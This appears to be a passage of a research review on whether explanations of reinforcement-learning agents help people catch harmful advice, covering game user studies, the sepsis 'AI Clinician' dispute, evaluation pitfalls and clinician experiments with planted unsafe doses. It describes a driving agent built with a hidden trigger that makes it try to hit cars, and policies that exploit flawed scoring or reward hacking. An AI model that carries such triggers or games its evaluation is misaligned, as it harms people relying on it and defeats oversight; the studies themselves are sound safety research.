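Many user studies ask participants to predict the agent's next action. This is easy to score, but agents may take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal, so Gyevnar and Towers doubt how much predicting a single action matters in practice. The Ms. Pac-Man results support their doubt. When participants read sentences stating the agent's next action, they identified its goal correctly only 28.7% of the time.

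The evaluation in *ReShap* (2026) still asks people to infer an Atari agent's action from a readable version of its policy, and to rate their trust in agents on a five-point scale. Trust ratings can help predict whether people will adopt a system, but they cannot show whether the system deserves that trust.

Naming the goal correctly is not enough to judge the agent. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested explanations that show how a Pac-Man screen would have to change for the agent to choose a different move. Participants had to identify the object that mattered most to each of three agents. One agent focused on energy pills, one on blue ghosts, and one on the normal ghosts it had to avoid. People who saw the explanations scored 1.65 out of 3 on average, compared with 0.8 for people who didn't. The explanations helped even though the altered screens produced the intended move in only 46% to 59%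 of cases.

The same people then chose which of two agents should play on their behalf, either to score more points or to survive longer. The explanations made no difference. The researchers suggest that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. People often assume the agent that survives longer will score more, but eating blue ghosts earns so many points that an aggressive agent can score higher. The explanations did not increase satisfaction either.

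To spot harmful advice, a person therefore needs to know what the agent is aiming for and what that aim leads to. An explanation can only be expected to reveal the aim, but an expert may already know its consequences.

### Better scores with a good adviser

Other studies measure how well people perform a task with an agent's help, and some report gains. In *ADESSE* (Schleibaum, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 28 people played taxi drivers on a 20-by-20 grid based on New York taxi records. Players earned 10 points for dropping off a passenger and lost 1 point for each step without one. At every step, an agent advised them where to go next, and they could accept or ignore the advice.

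The explanation was a map coloured by expected demand relative to the number of taxis. An arrow in every square showed what the agent would advise there, with darker arrows where the choice mattered more. Players could also see the main factors behind the demand forecast. For comparison, the same people also played with a set of five heat maps, and they took twelve steps with each type of explanation.

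With the ADESSE explanations, players gave higher ratings on all seven satisfaction questions and took about a quarter less time per choice than with the heat maps. They also scored higher on average, 98.18 against 90.18. The abstract lists the higher score as a finding, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The study had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it can't show that explaining the advice was better than just giving it.

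More importantly for harmful advice, Schleibaum and colleagues assume that the adviser is rational and never deceptive. An explanation that persuaded people to follow every suggestion could therefore do well on this test, but it would be dangerous with a faulty adviser.

*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) measured what people learned from an agent rather than how well they used its advice. Participants played three scored games, watched a well-trained agent play with explanations, and then played three more. The explanations used concepts familiar to players. In Connect 4, for example, one explanation for choosing column 4 was that it "provides center dominance and creates a three-in-a-row".

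In a Connect 4 study with 75 participants in five groups, people who saw these explanations improved significantly more than people who saw only the moves, the moves with their estimated values, or no information about the moves. The system chose the wrong explanation 13.9% of the time, but its explanations still worked about as well as ones built from expert-defined concepts.

A second experiment tested 105 people in seven groups on Lunar Lander. The basic concept explanations didn't help because the agent acts so often that the same reasons keep repeating. People improved significantly only when the system both left out concepts that were irrelevant at that moment and combined repeated explanations over several steps.

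These results show that concepts can teach people to play better when the agent is an expert, but not that people can catch an agent that plays badly. The system also uses a separate model to attach concepts to moves, and trains that model on labels generated by rules about the game state. Its explanation of a move can therefore correctly describe what the move achieves without giving the network's real reason for choosing it.

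An agent built around explicit subtasks avoids that problem. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) uses one in Overcooked-AI, a game in which a person and an agent cook together. One part of the agent, the manager, picks from twelve subtasks, such as putting an onion in a pot, and another part carries them out. The program can explain the agent's intention by reporting the current subtask directly, for example "I want to put onion in pot". The explanation comes from the part of the policy that directs the agent's moves.

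The researchers compared 14 people who played without explanations, 14 who read them on the screen and 10 who heard them. The average score was 125.00 without explanations and 114.17 with them, but the difference was not significant. Players who heard the explanations improved fastest, by 11.20 points per session compared with 5.39 for players who got none, but this was not significant either. Fernandes and Sardinha acknowledge that the study was too small to detect medium-sized effects, and most of the players were experienced gamers.

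They also noticed that the manager sometimes changed subtasks halfway through, so a statement that was faithful when the agent made it no longer matched what the agent did a moment later. Several people in the text group didn't notice the explanations until later sessions.

### Searching for planted faults

Asking people to find faults is closer to the problem of harmful advice. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) tested a system called LangXRL, which hides objects from an agent one at a time and measures how much its choice changes. The system then fills in a sentence with the most influential object, for example that the agent braked to avoid a pedestrian it saw moving right. Users can also edit what the agent observed and see whether its decision changes.

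The study had 14 participants, but only the seven who develop reinforcement-learning systems looked for faults. The researchers planted faults by overriding the agents' decisions at ten moments in a driving simulation and ten in StarCraft II. In the driving task, the developers found 61 of 70 faults (ten for each developer), or 87.1%. With an older system that imitates explanations written by people, they found 66.2%. The abstract's "20.9% more" is the difference in percentage points.

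The developers also reported 33 driving decisions that the researchers had not altered. Other practitioners agreed that 27 of these were abnormal, so the system helped developers find some of the agents' own mistakes.

The planted faults were probably easier to find than real ones. The explanation came from the agent's network, but the faulty action did not, so the two often didn't match. One developer said the way to spot a fault was to notice, for example, that the system highlights a soldier's low health, which usually makes the agent hide, but the soldier attacks. When a harmful policy chooses the action itself, the explanation and the action can match.

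All 14 participants then drove a car among cars driven by the agents. They reached their destination without a collision in 90.3% of attempts after using LangXRL and in 68.4% after using the older system. LangXRL had an interactive display, while the older system's explanations were plain text, so the interface may account for some of the gain.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) also found a benefit in letting people investigate an agent. The researchers built a driving agent that behaved normally until it was in the second lane with another car just below it on the screen, and from then on tried to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students knew what the fault was and had to work out what triggered it. Eight used a tool that finds clips matching a description, such as the agent starting in lane 2 and ending in lane 4, and five watched a prepared selection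 of clips.

Four of the eight identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five. But four of the five had guessed it correctly after seeing just two videos. Three of them later switched to a vaguer answer, apparently because they couldn't call up the clips they needed to check their guess. The groups are too small for statistical tests, but the results suggest that people need a way to test their suspicions as well as form them.

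Nonexperts have fared worse. *ACTER* (2024) showed people simulated car crashes, with explanations of how a different sequence of actions could have avoided them. These explanations did not help people diagnose or correct the failures any better than explanations that suggested no change. The paper notes that participants had to follow long chains of events, whereas earlier studies showed one state at a time.

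### Noticing that an update made an agent worse

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that lay users can learn to reject a bad policy. In the experiment, 280 people trained an agent that collects coloured balls in a grid. The agent earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every step. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected moves they disagreed with. The program then offered them the agent that best matched their corrections from a set trained in advance.

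The researchers warned participants that the new agent could be worse than the old one. Three groups saw the two agents side by side before choosing between them. One group saw them on the board the participants had just corrected, another on a random board, and the third on the board where the agents' scores differed most. A control group received every update automatically, and 65% of those updates improved the average score over 18 test boards.

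When an update made the agent worse on average, people who saw the contrasting board chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the board they had just corrected chose correctly only 42.0% of the time, so they accepted most of the harmful updates. They had seen whether their corrections worked on that board but not what the new agent did on other boards. When an update helped, they judged its effect on the corrected board more accurately than the other group did (89.8% versus 77.7%).

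Satisfaction ratings did not reflect this difference. The same-board and contrasting-board groups rated their demonstrations almost equally, at 4.98 and 4.90. The same-board group gave theirs higher ratings for showing the effect of their feedback. That was reasonable, but the rating measured how clearly people saw the change, and they also needed to know whether it was an improvement.

Choosing the contrasting demonstration took information that a real system might not have. The program found the contrasting board by calculating both agents' scores with the same points that defined success. Anyone who can calculate those scores can reject a harmful update without consulting the user. If the reward leaves out the harm, the program may pick a board that doesn't show it. The program could instead look for situations where the two agents act differently, whatever their scores. Solomon and colleagues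 cite earlier work on showing people such differences but did not test that approach here.

Participants also knew how many points each ball and each step in lava was worth, so they didn't have to work out what counted as harm. Solomon and colleagues caution that the results may differ for professionals or when the stakes are high, since their participants were not experts and the task was a simple grid.

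## Sepsis treatment: checking a policy's advice against known hazards

People in the ball-collecting experiment knew how many points they would lose for each mistake. Doctors treating sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, have no such scores. They give intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Too little treatment can deprive the organs of blood, and too much can also damage them. Doctors still disagree about how much of each a patient needs and when to start.

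Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used hospital records to try to learn how best to treat the condition. Other researchers criticised their policy, the AI Clinician, in detail, and a team that included some of its developers later checked it against a list of known dangers.

### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

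The records covered 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. The researchers took up to 72 hours of each stay, divided them into four-hour periods, and described each period with 48 variables, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering program sorted similar periods into 750 groups, and each group became a state. Each action combined one of five dose levels of fluid with one of five dose levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible actions. The only reward was 100 points if the patient was alive after 90 days, or minus 100 if the patient had died.

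The researchers then counted how often patients in each state moved to each of the other states after each dose. These counts form a simulated intensive-care unit small enough for a program to calculate the best action in every state, as Jueng could for the grid. The researchers left out moves that appeared fewer than five times so that the policy would choose among doses that doctors had given.

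The policy is a table of 750 rows and 25 columns, with no neural network, so anyone with the table can look up the recommended dose for a state. The policy is still hard to judge because each state is a numbered cluster of patients with no medical name, and nobody can tell from a Q-value alone whether the patient records support it.

The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In a second database of 79,073 American admissions, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have given them 30% of the time. The policy's estimated value in that database was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Because the reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death, these values correspond to survival rates of about 92% and 78%, ignoring the small discount for delay.

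That would be a very large gain. Randomised trials have since compared lower and higher fluid volumes, and Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, report that mortality was similar, including in a trial that combined less fluid with earlier vasopressors. The trials did not test the AI Clinician's individual doses, but they do not suggest that the general direction of its advice saves so many lives.

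### Scoring a policy on patients it never treated

Nobody had treated a patient on the AI Clinician's advice, so the researchers estimated its value from patients whose doctors happened to act as it would have. The method, weighted importance sampling, averages the patients' outcomes but gives each patient *i* a weight:

$$V = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

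Here *G* is the patient's discounted reward, and each fraction compares how often the policy and the doctors would give the dose *a* that the patient received in state *s*. The researchers assumed that the policy gives its recommended dose 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% over the remaining 24 doses.

Suppose doctors gave the recommended dose to 20% of patients in some state, and a particular other dose to another 20%. A patient's weight is multiplied by 0.99/0.2, or 4.95, if they received the recommended dose, and by about 0.002 if they received the other. One disagreement makes a record count roughly 2,400 times less than an agreement would. An average record contains about 14 decisions. If doctors and policy agreed on half of all decisions at random, they would agree on every decision for only one patient in 16,384. The researchers tested their models on 3,417 patients, so a handful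 of records could determine the score.

Three of the AI Clinician's developers had helped write about such problems in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018). The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) cites that paper to explain why evaluating a policy from past records is fundamentally hard, with sepsis as the example. The survey adds that estimates become unreliable when the learned policy differs greatly from the doctors', and that they depend on how accurately researchers can reconstruct the doctors' policy.

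Records can also make a good treatment look harmful, because doctors treat the sickest patients most often. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 8% in mild ones, and doctors give it to 90 of 100 severe patients and 10 of 100 mild ones. About 37 of the 100 treated patients die, compared with 14 of the 100 untreated. If the state leaves out severity, the drug seems to more than double the death rate, although it helps both groups. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020) warns that an evaluation with this fault could wrongly find "never treating" to be a good policy.

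### Why giving no drugs scored well

In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed to a chart in the 2018 AI Clinician paper in which a policy of giving no drugs outscored the doctors in most of 500 versions of the model. They argued that the scoring method let the AI Clinician avoid hard cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts in full against the doctors but hardly counts against a policy that would have treated the patient differently.

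Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the method evaluates a no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. If the same bias had shaped the AI Clinician, it would mostly recommend giving nothing, but it recommends more vasopressor than doctors do.

The reply explains the odd result and shows that the policy had not simply learned to withhold treatment. But the method that overrated the no-drug policy also produced the AI Clinician's score, and Komorowski and colleagues agree that the records support little inference where doctors and the policy differ. They report that their simulated unit reproduced the real death rate, 22.47% against 22.5%. That test used the doctors' own policy, so it doesn't show that the simulation is accurate for doses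 doctors seldom chose. In 237 of the 750 states, the policy recommended a dose that no more than 5% of patients had received.

Jeter and colleagues also objected to a reward that ignores everything before day 90, because the policy then gets no direct signal that low blood pressure needs treatment. They built their own version from the data of 5,366 patients and described one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours while their policy advised no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the example came from a different model and a single, unusual patient. They defended the long-term reward by citing trials in which improving short-term measures such as blood pressure led to worse survival. Both sides have a point, since rewarding normal blood pressure can encourage reward hacking, while rewarding only survival means the policy must learn the role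 of blood pressure from noisy records.

The four-hour periods add to that noise. A patient's blood pressure can drop sharply, a doctor can give a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover, all within one period. The summary may then look as if the doctor gave the drug to treat normal blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge that four hours is coarse.

The two groups came closest to agreeing about explanations. The 2018 paper had ranked the variables that best predicted whether the policy would give each drug, and called the policy interpretable because the top-ranked ones made medical sense. Jeter and colleagues imagined a policy that copies doctors except that it withdraws treatment from patients with many other illnesses. Komorowski and colleagues replied that their ranking would reveal the influence of those illnesses, as intended. But an importance ranking doesn't show whether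 a variable makes treatment more or less likely, so it would look much the same if the policy treated those patients more aggressively. Both groups agree that the ranking cannot explain the dose for an individual patient, which is what someone at the bedside needs. Intensive-care staff interviewed for *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management* (Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues, 2024) said they would want a clear rationale.

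### Testing on current patients

Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients and needed prospective testing, meaning tests on new patients during their treatment. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, a public record of a British study that received ethical approval in January 2022, describes a test in "shadow mode", where the doctors on duty do not see the recommendations. A follow-up, XP2, was to run the system at the bedside in four intensive-care units, with 64 participants, to prepare for a randomised trial. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, lists the study as not yet enrolling. AI Analytics' copy, *AI Clinician XP2*, retrieved in June 2026, lists its status as unknown and its last update as February 2023.

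Nguyen and colleagues concluded in May 2026 that the lack of randomised trials remains a major barrier to using "AI clinicians". Some trials test narrower tools. For example, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Precision resuscitation with crystalloids in sepsis* describes a 2,012-participant trial of an algorithm's alert about the type of fluid, rather than a learned dosing policy.

Researchers still train and score policies on old records. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) estimated the value of their steroid policy at 1.94, against 1.84 for doctors. Their reward is 1 for survival and −1 for death, plus bonuses of at most 0.15 a day for up to seven days. Since 38.6% of the patients died, the doctors' true average can hardly have exceeded 1.3. The estimate of 1.84 is well above that, so there is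 little reason to trust the estimate for the policy, which was never used to treat these patients.

### Four hazards

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), including Komorowski, asked how often the policy recommends something that experts consider dangerous, a question that can be answered better from the records. The method comes from safety engineering, where developers list the hazards, test the system against them, change it and test again. The results become part of a safety case, which Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, describe as a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use.

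Festor and colleagues used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazards. Blood pressure here is the mean arterial pressure in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, roughly indicates how much fluid is in the circulation.

| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Data points with this condition | Doctors' hazardous decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
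| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Highest dose of vasopressor | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Blood pressure 55 or less, low central venous pressure | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Blood pressure 75 or more, high central venous pressure, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest dose of fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

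A data point is one decision about one patient, so a patient can appear many times. Among the 984,269 data points, doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions, and the AI Clinician recommended 20,079. (The doctors' counts in the table add up to 22,489, which is 1,000 more than the published total, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.) The AI Clinician did significantly better than doctors on three hazards, but the difference was not significant for patients with low pressure in both the arteries and the veins.

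The doctors' total is about 2.2% of all data points, but this understates how common the hazards are because most patients at most times had none of the four conditions. When blood pressure fell below 55, doctors gave little or no treatment more than half the time.

Some of these decisions were probably reasonable. Doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ damage, and Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors tolerated it because those patients were otherwise fairly well. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure, and the data probably include dying patients whose doctors had stopped active treatment. The study did not examine what happened to patients after hazardous decisions, so a lower count of those decisions does not necessarily mean fewer injuries. It also tested the policy on conditions that the doctors'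 earlier doses had produced. Patients treated on the policy's advice from the start might reach other conditions that carry different hazards.

### What a 30-point penalty does

Festor and colleagues then added a 30-point penalty to the reward for every decision in the records that matched one of the four hazards, and retrained the policy. They chose the size of the penalty by trial and error. The retrained policy recommended 18,929 hazardous decisions, 12% fewer than the doctors made but only about 6% fewer than the original policy recommended.

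The policy still recommends a penalized action when its expected gain over the alternatives is larger than the penalty. Since average reward is 200*p* − 100, the 30-point penalty is equivalent to 15 percentage points of survival. Suppose the values estimated from the records are 80 for leaving a patient with very low blood pressure untreated and 45 for giving a small dose of vasopressor. The penalty lowers the first value to 50, so the policy still recommends no treatment. Such estimates can easily arise because the patients whom doctors left untreated were often the ones most likely to survive.

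Grouping patients into clusters may weaken the penalty further. If the retrained policy kept the original clusters, it gives the same recommendation to everyone in a cluster. If only a tenth of a cluster's untreated patients had pressure below 55, the average penalty for giving nothing is 3 points instead of 30. A larger penalty would outweigh more of the policy's value estimates, but it might also push the policy towards doses that are dangerous in other ways. A shield blocks a forbidden action whatever value the policy estimates for it.

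### Why 99.5 and 90 are not comparable

Festor and colleagues estimated the original policy's value at 99.5 and the retrained policy's at 90. The two values use different rewards, so the 9.5-point difference does not show that making the policy safer reduced its performance. The first value is based only on survival, while the second also subtracts penalties. Suppose two policies save exactly the same patients, and one patient in three receives one dose with a 30-point penalty. The policies are equal when scored by survival alone, but including the penalties lowers the average by 10 points, even though no patient's outcome is worse.

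We therefore can't tell from the drop whether the retrained policy would lead to more deaths. Finding out would require scoring both policies by survival alone, and then both with the penalties. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties should lower the estimate, but they need that comparison to support their statement that retraining did not harm performance.

The estimates also imply implausible survival rates. On the original scale, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody dies. The same evaluation gives doctors a value of 0, which would mean that half their patients die, but the 90-day death rate in the 2018 paper was 18.9%.

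### Hazards missing from the list

The count of 18,929 covers four hazards, and a policy could score zero on all of them while recommending something else that injures patients. Festor and colleagues name several dangers they left out, such as giving rapid fluid to people with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. Two years earlier, Habli and colleagues had described another. The AI Clinician bases its recommendations only on the patient's current state, not on previous doses, so it could recommend a sudden change in vasopressor dose that doctors would normally avoid. Developers can add a rule for each of these hazards if someone thinks of it and the records contain the necessary measurements.

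Patients lose fluid through their skin and breath, and hospital records cannot capture how much. Habli and colleagues warn that the system might therefore recommend more fluid even when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much.

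## Intensive-care doctors given unsafe advice with explanations

When a harmful dose is not on a developer's list of hazards, patients depend on a doctor noticing that it is wrong and refusing to give it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it, makes doctors less likely to do so. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described this tendency in aviation and later found it in medicine. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

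Many researchers hope that a doctor who receives a dangerous recommendation will read the explanation, find something wrong with it and reject the advice. Some of the developers of the AI Clinician have tested parts of this idea in experiments with doctors.

### Six patients in a simulated ward

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, asked 38 intensive-care doctors to treat six simulated patients with sepsis. Each doctor entered a room with a mannequin, a vital-signs monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher, who gave only standardised answers. After assessing the patient, the doctor chose hourly doses of fluid and the vasopressor noradrenaline, and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion (or a second opinion, if they were senior themselves).

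A screen then showed a recommended dose of each drug with four explanations. The doctor chose doses again and said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically. This last question separates advice the doctor only disagrees with from advice they consider dangerous.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, but told the doctors that the AI system supposedly producing them had done well on past records and had not been tested on current patients. Each doctor received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, for a total of 152 safe and 76 unsafe. The first was always safe, to establish some trust. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure.

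The four explanations were typical of those that developers attach to reinforcement-learning systems:

- a sentence on how much better the recommended dose's Q-value was than those of the alternatives
- the change in short-term risk of death that the system predicted after a change in dose
- the five patient measurements that contributed most to the recommendation
- the three past cases that had most influenced the system's training

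### How many unsafe doses got through

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, so they could clearly tell the two apart. But about 13 of the 76 unsafe doses would still have gone ahead if a machine had been giving the drugs.

The paper's abstract gives a higher figure of 92% for unsafe recommendations because it also counts cases where the doctor didn't stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues assume this would usually have led to a rejection. The 29% for safe recommendations counts only those that doctors stopped, so the fair comparison is with the 83% of unsafe recommendations they stopped.

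Some of the requests for help had little to do with the advice, because doctors wanted another opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation. The share rose to 57% after unsafe advice and was 36% after safe advice, so unsafe recommendations made doctors more hesitant. Doctors with less than five years in intensive care asked for help in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for the others. Festor and colleagues suggest that junior doctors might need access to senior advice when they use some of these tools.

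One in three recommendations in the experiment was unsafe, far more than a hospital would tolerate. If a real system gave one unsafe recommendation in 20, and doctors stopped the same shares of safe and unsafe recommendations as in the simulation, then out of every 100 recommendations they would stop about 4 of the 5 unsafe ones and 28 of the 95 safe ones. Most refusals would be false alarms. Doctors might also become less careful if they learned that the system was usually right.

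### Refusing advice and still following it part of the way

Seeing a recommendation changed the doctor's prescription in 105 of the 228 cases. To measure how far a doctor moved towards the advice, the researchers used a standard ratio:

$$\text{influence} = \frac{\text{final dose} - \text{initial dose}}{\text{recommended dose} - \text{initial dose}}$$

A ratio of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The ratio did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Because unsafe doses were much further from the doctors' first choices, the same ratio can mean a much larger change in dose.

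If a doctor first chooses 0.10 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute and moves a fifth of the way towards the advice, a safe recommendation of 0.15 raises the dose to 0.11. An unsafe recommendation of 0.50 raises it to 0.18, even if the doctor would have stopped a machine from giving 0.50. The average changes in the study were of this size, at 0.01 after safe advice and 0.08 after unsafe advice. Fluid doses changed more after safe advice, by 80 millilitres an hour compared with 40 after unsafe advice.

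Seeing a dangerous dose recommended can therefore lead doctors to give more of the drug, even if they refuse that dose. A second opinion may be one safeguard, since the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice in the simulation also tended to ask for one.

Colleagues can also influence a doctor's decision. In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the recommended dose. Of the 38 doctors, 36 kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, had decided to stop an unsafe dose but then agreed to let it go ahead. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this would happen in a hospital, where a colleague might not follow a script and might outrank the doctor.

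### Where the doctors looked

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, but the equipment worked for only 19 of them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted fixations, the moments when a person's gaze rests on one spot. The screen with the advice drew an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommended doses.

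Doctors fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe. The difference was not statistically significant, but a calculation after the experiment suggested that 19 doctors were too few to detect one. The study therefore does not show whether doctors turned to the explanations more when advice looked wrong.

Doctors also didn't look back at the chart, the monitor or the mannequin more often after unsafe advice. Perhaps they recognised an extreme dose immediately and saw no need to investigate. They had already chosen their own doses, so they could compare the advice with those.

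After the experiment, the doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 4, but the past cases scored only 1.4. The ratings did not correlate with how often doctors had looked at each explanation. Neither measure shows whether an explanation helped. A block of text takes longer to read than a chart, and a confusing explanation may hold a person's gaze. The mismatch is still another reason to distrust ratings, which were also a poor guide when lay people watched Ms. Pac-Man.

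### One explanation for two opposite doses

For each patient, Nagendran and colleagues wrote one set of explanations and showed it with both the safe and the unsafe recommendation. They acknowledge that this limits what we can learn about explanations from the simulation. Changing the explanations would have added another variable and required more groups of doctors.

The screen therefore showed the same important measurements and the same influential cases whether the dose was sensible or dangerous. Because the explanations did not depend on the dose, they could not reveal what was wrong with a dangerous one. Spending twice as long reading them would not have helped doctors much, though it might have led someone to notice that the explanation and the dose didn't match.

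The experiment also had no group that saw the advice without explanations, so it is unknown whether such a group would have stopped more or fewer than 83% of the unsafe doses. The researchers deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme. In a pilot, specialists agreed with 93% of the researchers' labels of safe and unsafe, so most doctors could probably have recognised the unsafe doses unaided. The 83% is best read as how often doctors catch gross errors when they have time and have already reached their own decision.

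### Advice with and without an explanation

An earlier experiment by the same team compared the AI's advice with and without an explanation. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) showed 86 intensive-care doctors the records of patients with sepsis on a computer and asked them to choose doses of fluid and vasopressor. Each doctor saw some patients' records alone and others with one of three additions: the range of doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with an explanation. The researchers then compared doses for the same patient across the four conditions.

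| Added to the patient's records | Average change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Average change in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes were statistically significant for both kinds of AI advice but not for other doctors' doses. Adding an explanation to the recommendation made no substantial difference.

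The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient came closest to the average for their cluster of similar patients. This showed why the system put the patient in that cluster, but not why patients in that cluster should get the recommended dose, which a doctor needs to know to decide whether to follow the advice. Several doctors commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. On average, doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5, and those who rated them higher did not follow the advice more closely.

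The explanation may have helped doctors even though the averages were similar. Doctors could have followed good recommendations more closely and bad ones less closely, and the two changes could have cancelled out. The researchers could not check this because they used the AI Clinician's real recommendations, and sepsis has no agreed right dose to compare them with.

### Wrong antidepressants with reasons attached

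An experiment has to vary both the advice and the explanation to find out whether explanations help people reject bad advice. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) did this in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, with 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, who chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Each clinician made 5 choices without advice and 12 with it. Eight of the 12 recommendations were correct and four were wrong, according to five specialists. The researchers told clinicians that each recommendation came from a different model, so that one mistake would not make them distrust the rest.

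The clinicians saw the advice either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. A "placebo" explanation stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. A feature-based explanation listed four parts of the medical history that had contributed to the recommendation. A heuristic-based explanation gave prescribing rules that applied to the patient, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

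The specialists scored each drug 0 for a poor choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 1 for the best. Without advice, clinicians averaged 0.357.

| Explanation | Average score with correct advice | Average score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Heuristic-based | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Correct advice didn't significantly improve clinicians' choices, but wrong advice made them worse, with an average of 0.299 across all four conditions. None of the explanations raised scores with wrong advice to the level of clinicians who had no advice.

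Clinicians scored lowest, at 0.262, when the wrong advice came with feature-based explanations, and Jacobs and colleagues conclude that such explanations can make overreliance worse. Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the significant difference is from the 0.357 that clinicians scored without advice. Most of that gap comes from the wrong advice itself, which lowered the score to 0.298 even without an explanation. The further drop of 0.036 is within the margin of error. The higher score with prescribing rules is also uncertain, but plausible, because a clinician can check whether a rule fits the drug.

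The clinicians were about as confident with wrong advice as with correct advice. They rated their confidence 3.62 out of 5 with wrong advice, 3.65 with correct advice and 3.67 with none.

Scepticism did not make clinicians more accurate. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% of those who had no familiarity with it, but accuracy fell slightly as familiarity rose. Following every recommendation would have given an accuracy of 0.667, so a clinician who rejected them all would have turned down more good advice than bad.

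Jacobs and colleagues invented all the recommendations, and their clinicians worked online from short descriptions. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar experiment on diagnosis, in which Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations did not remove the effect.

### Errors that are harder to see

Wrong advice does more damage when it looks plausible. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 50 mammograms. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Even they did far worse with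 wrong suggestions than the intensive-care doctors had done with extreme doses.

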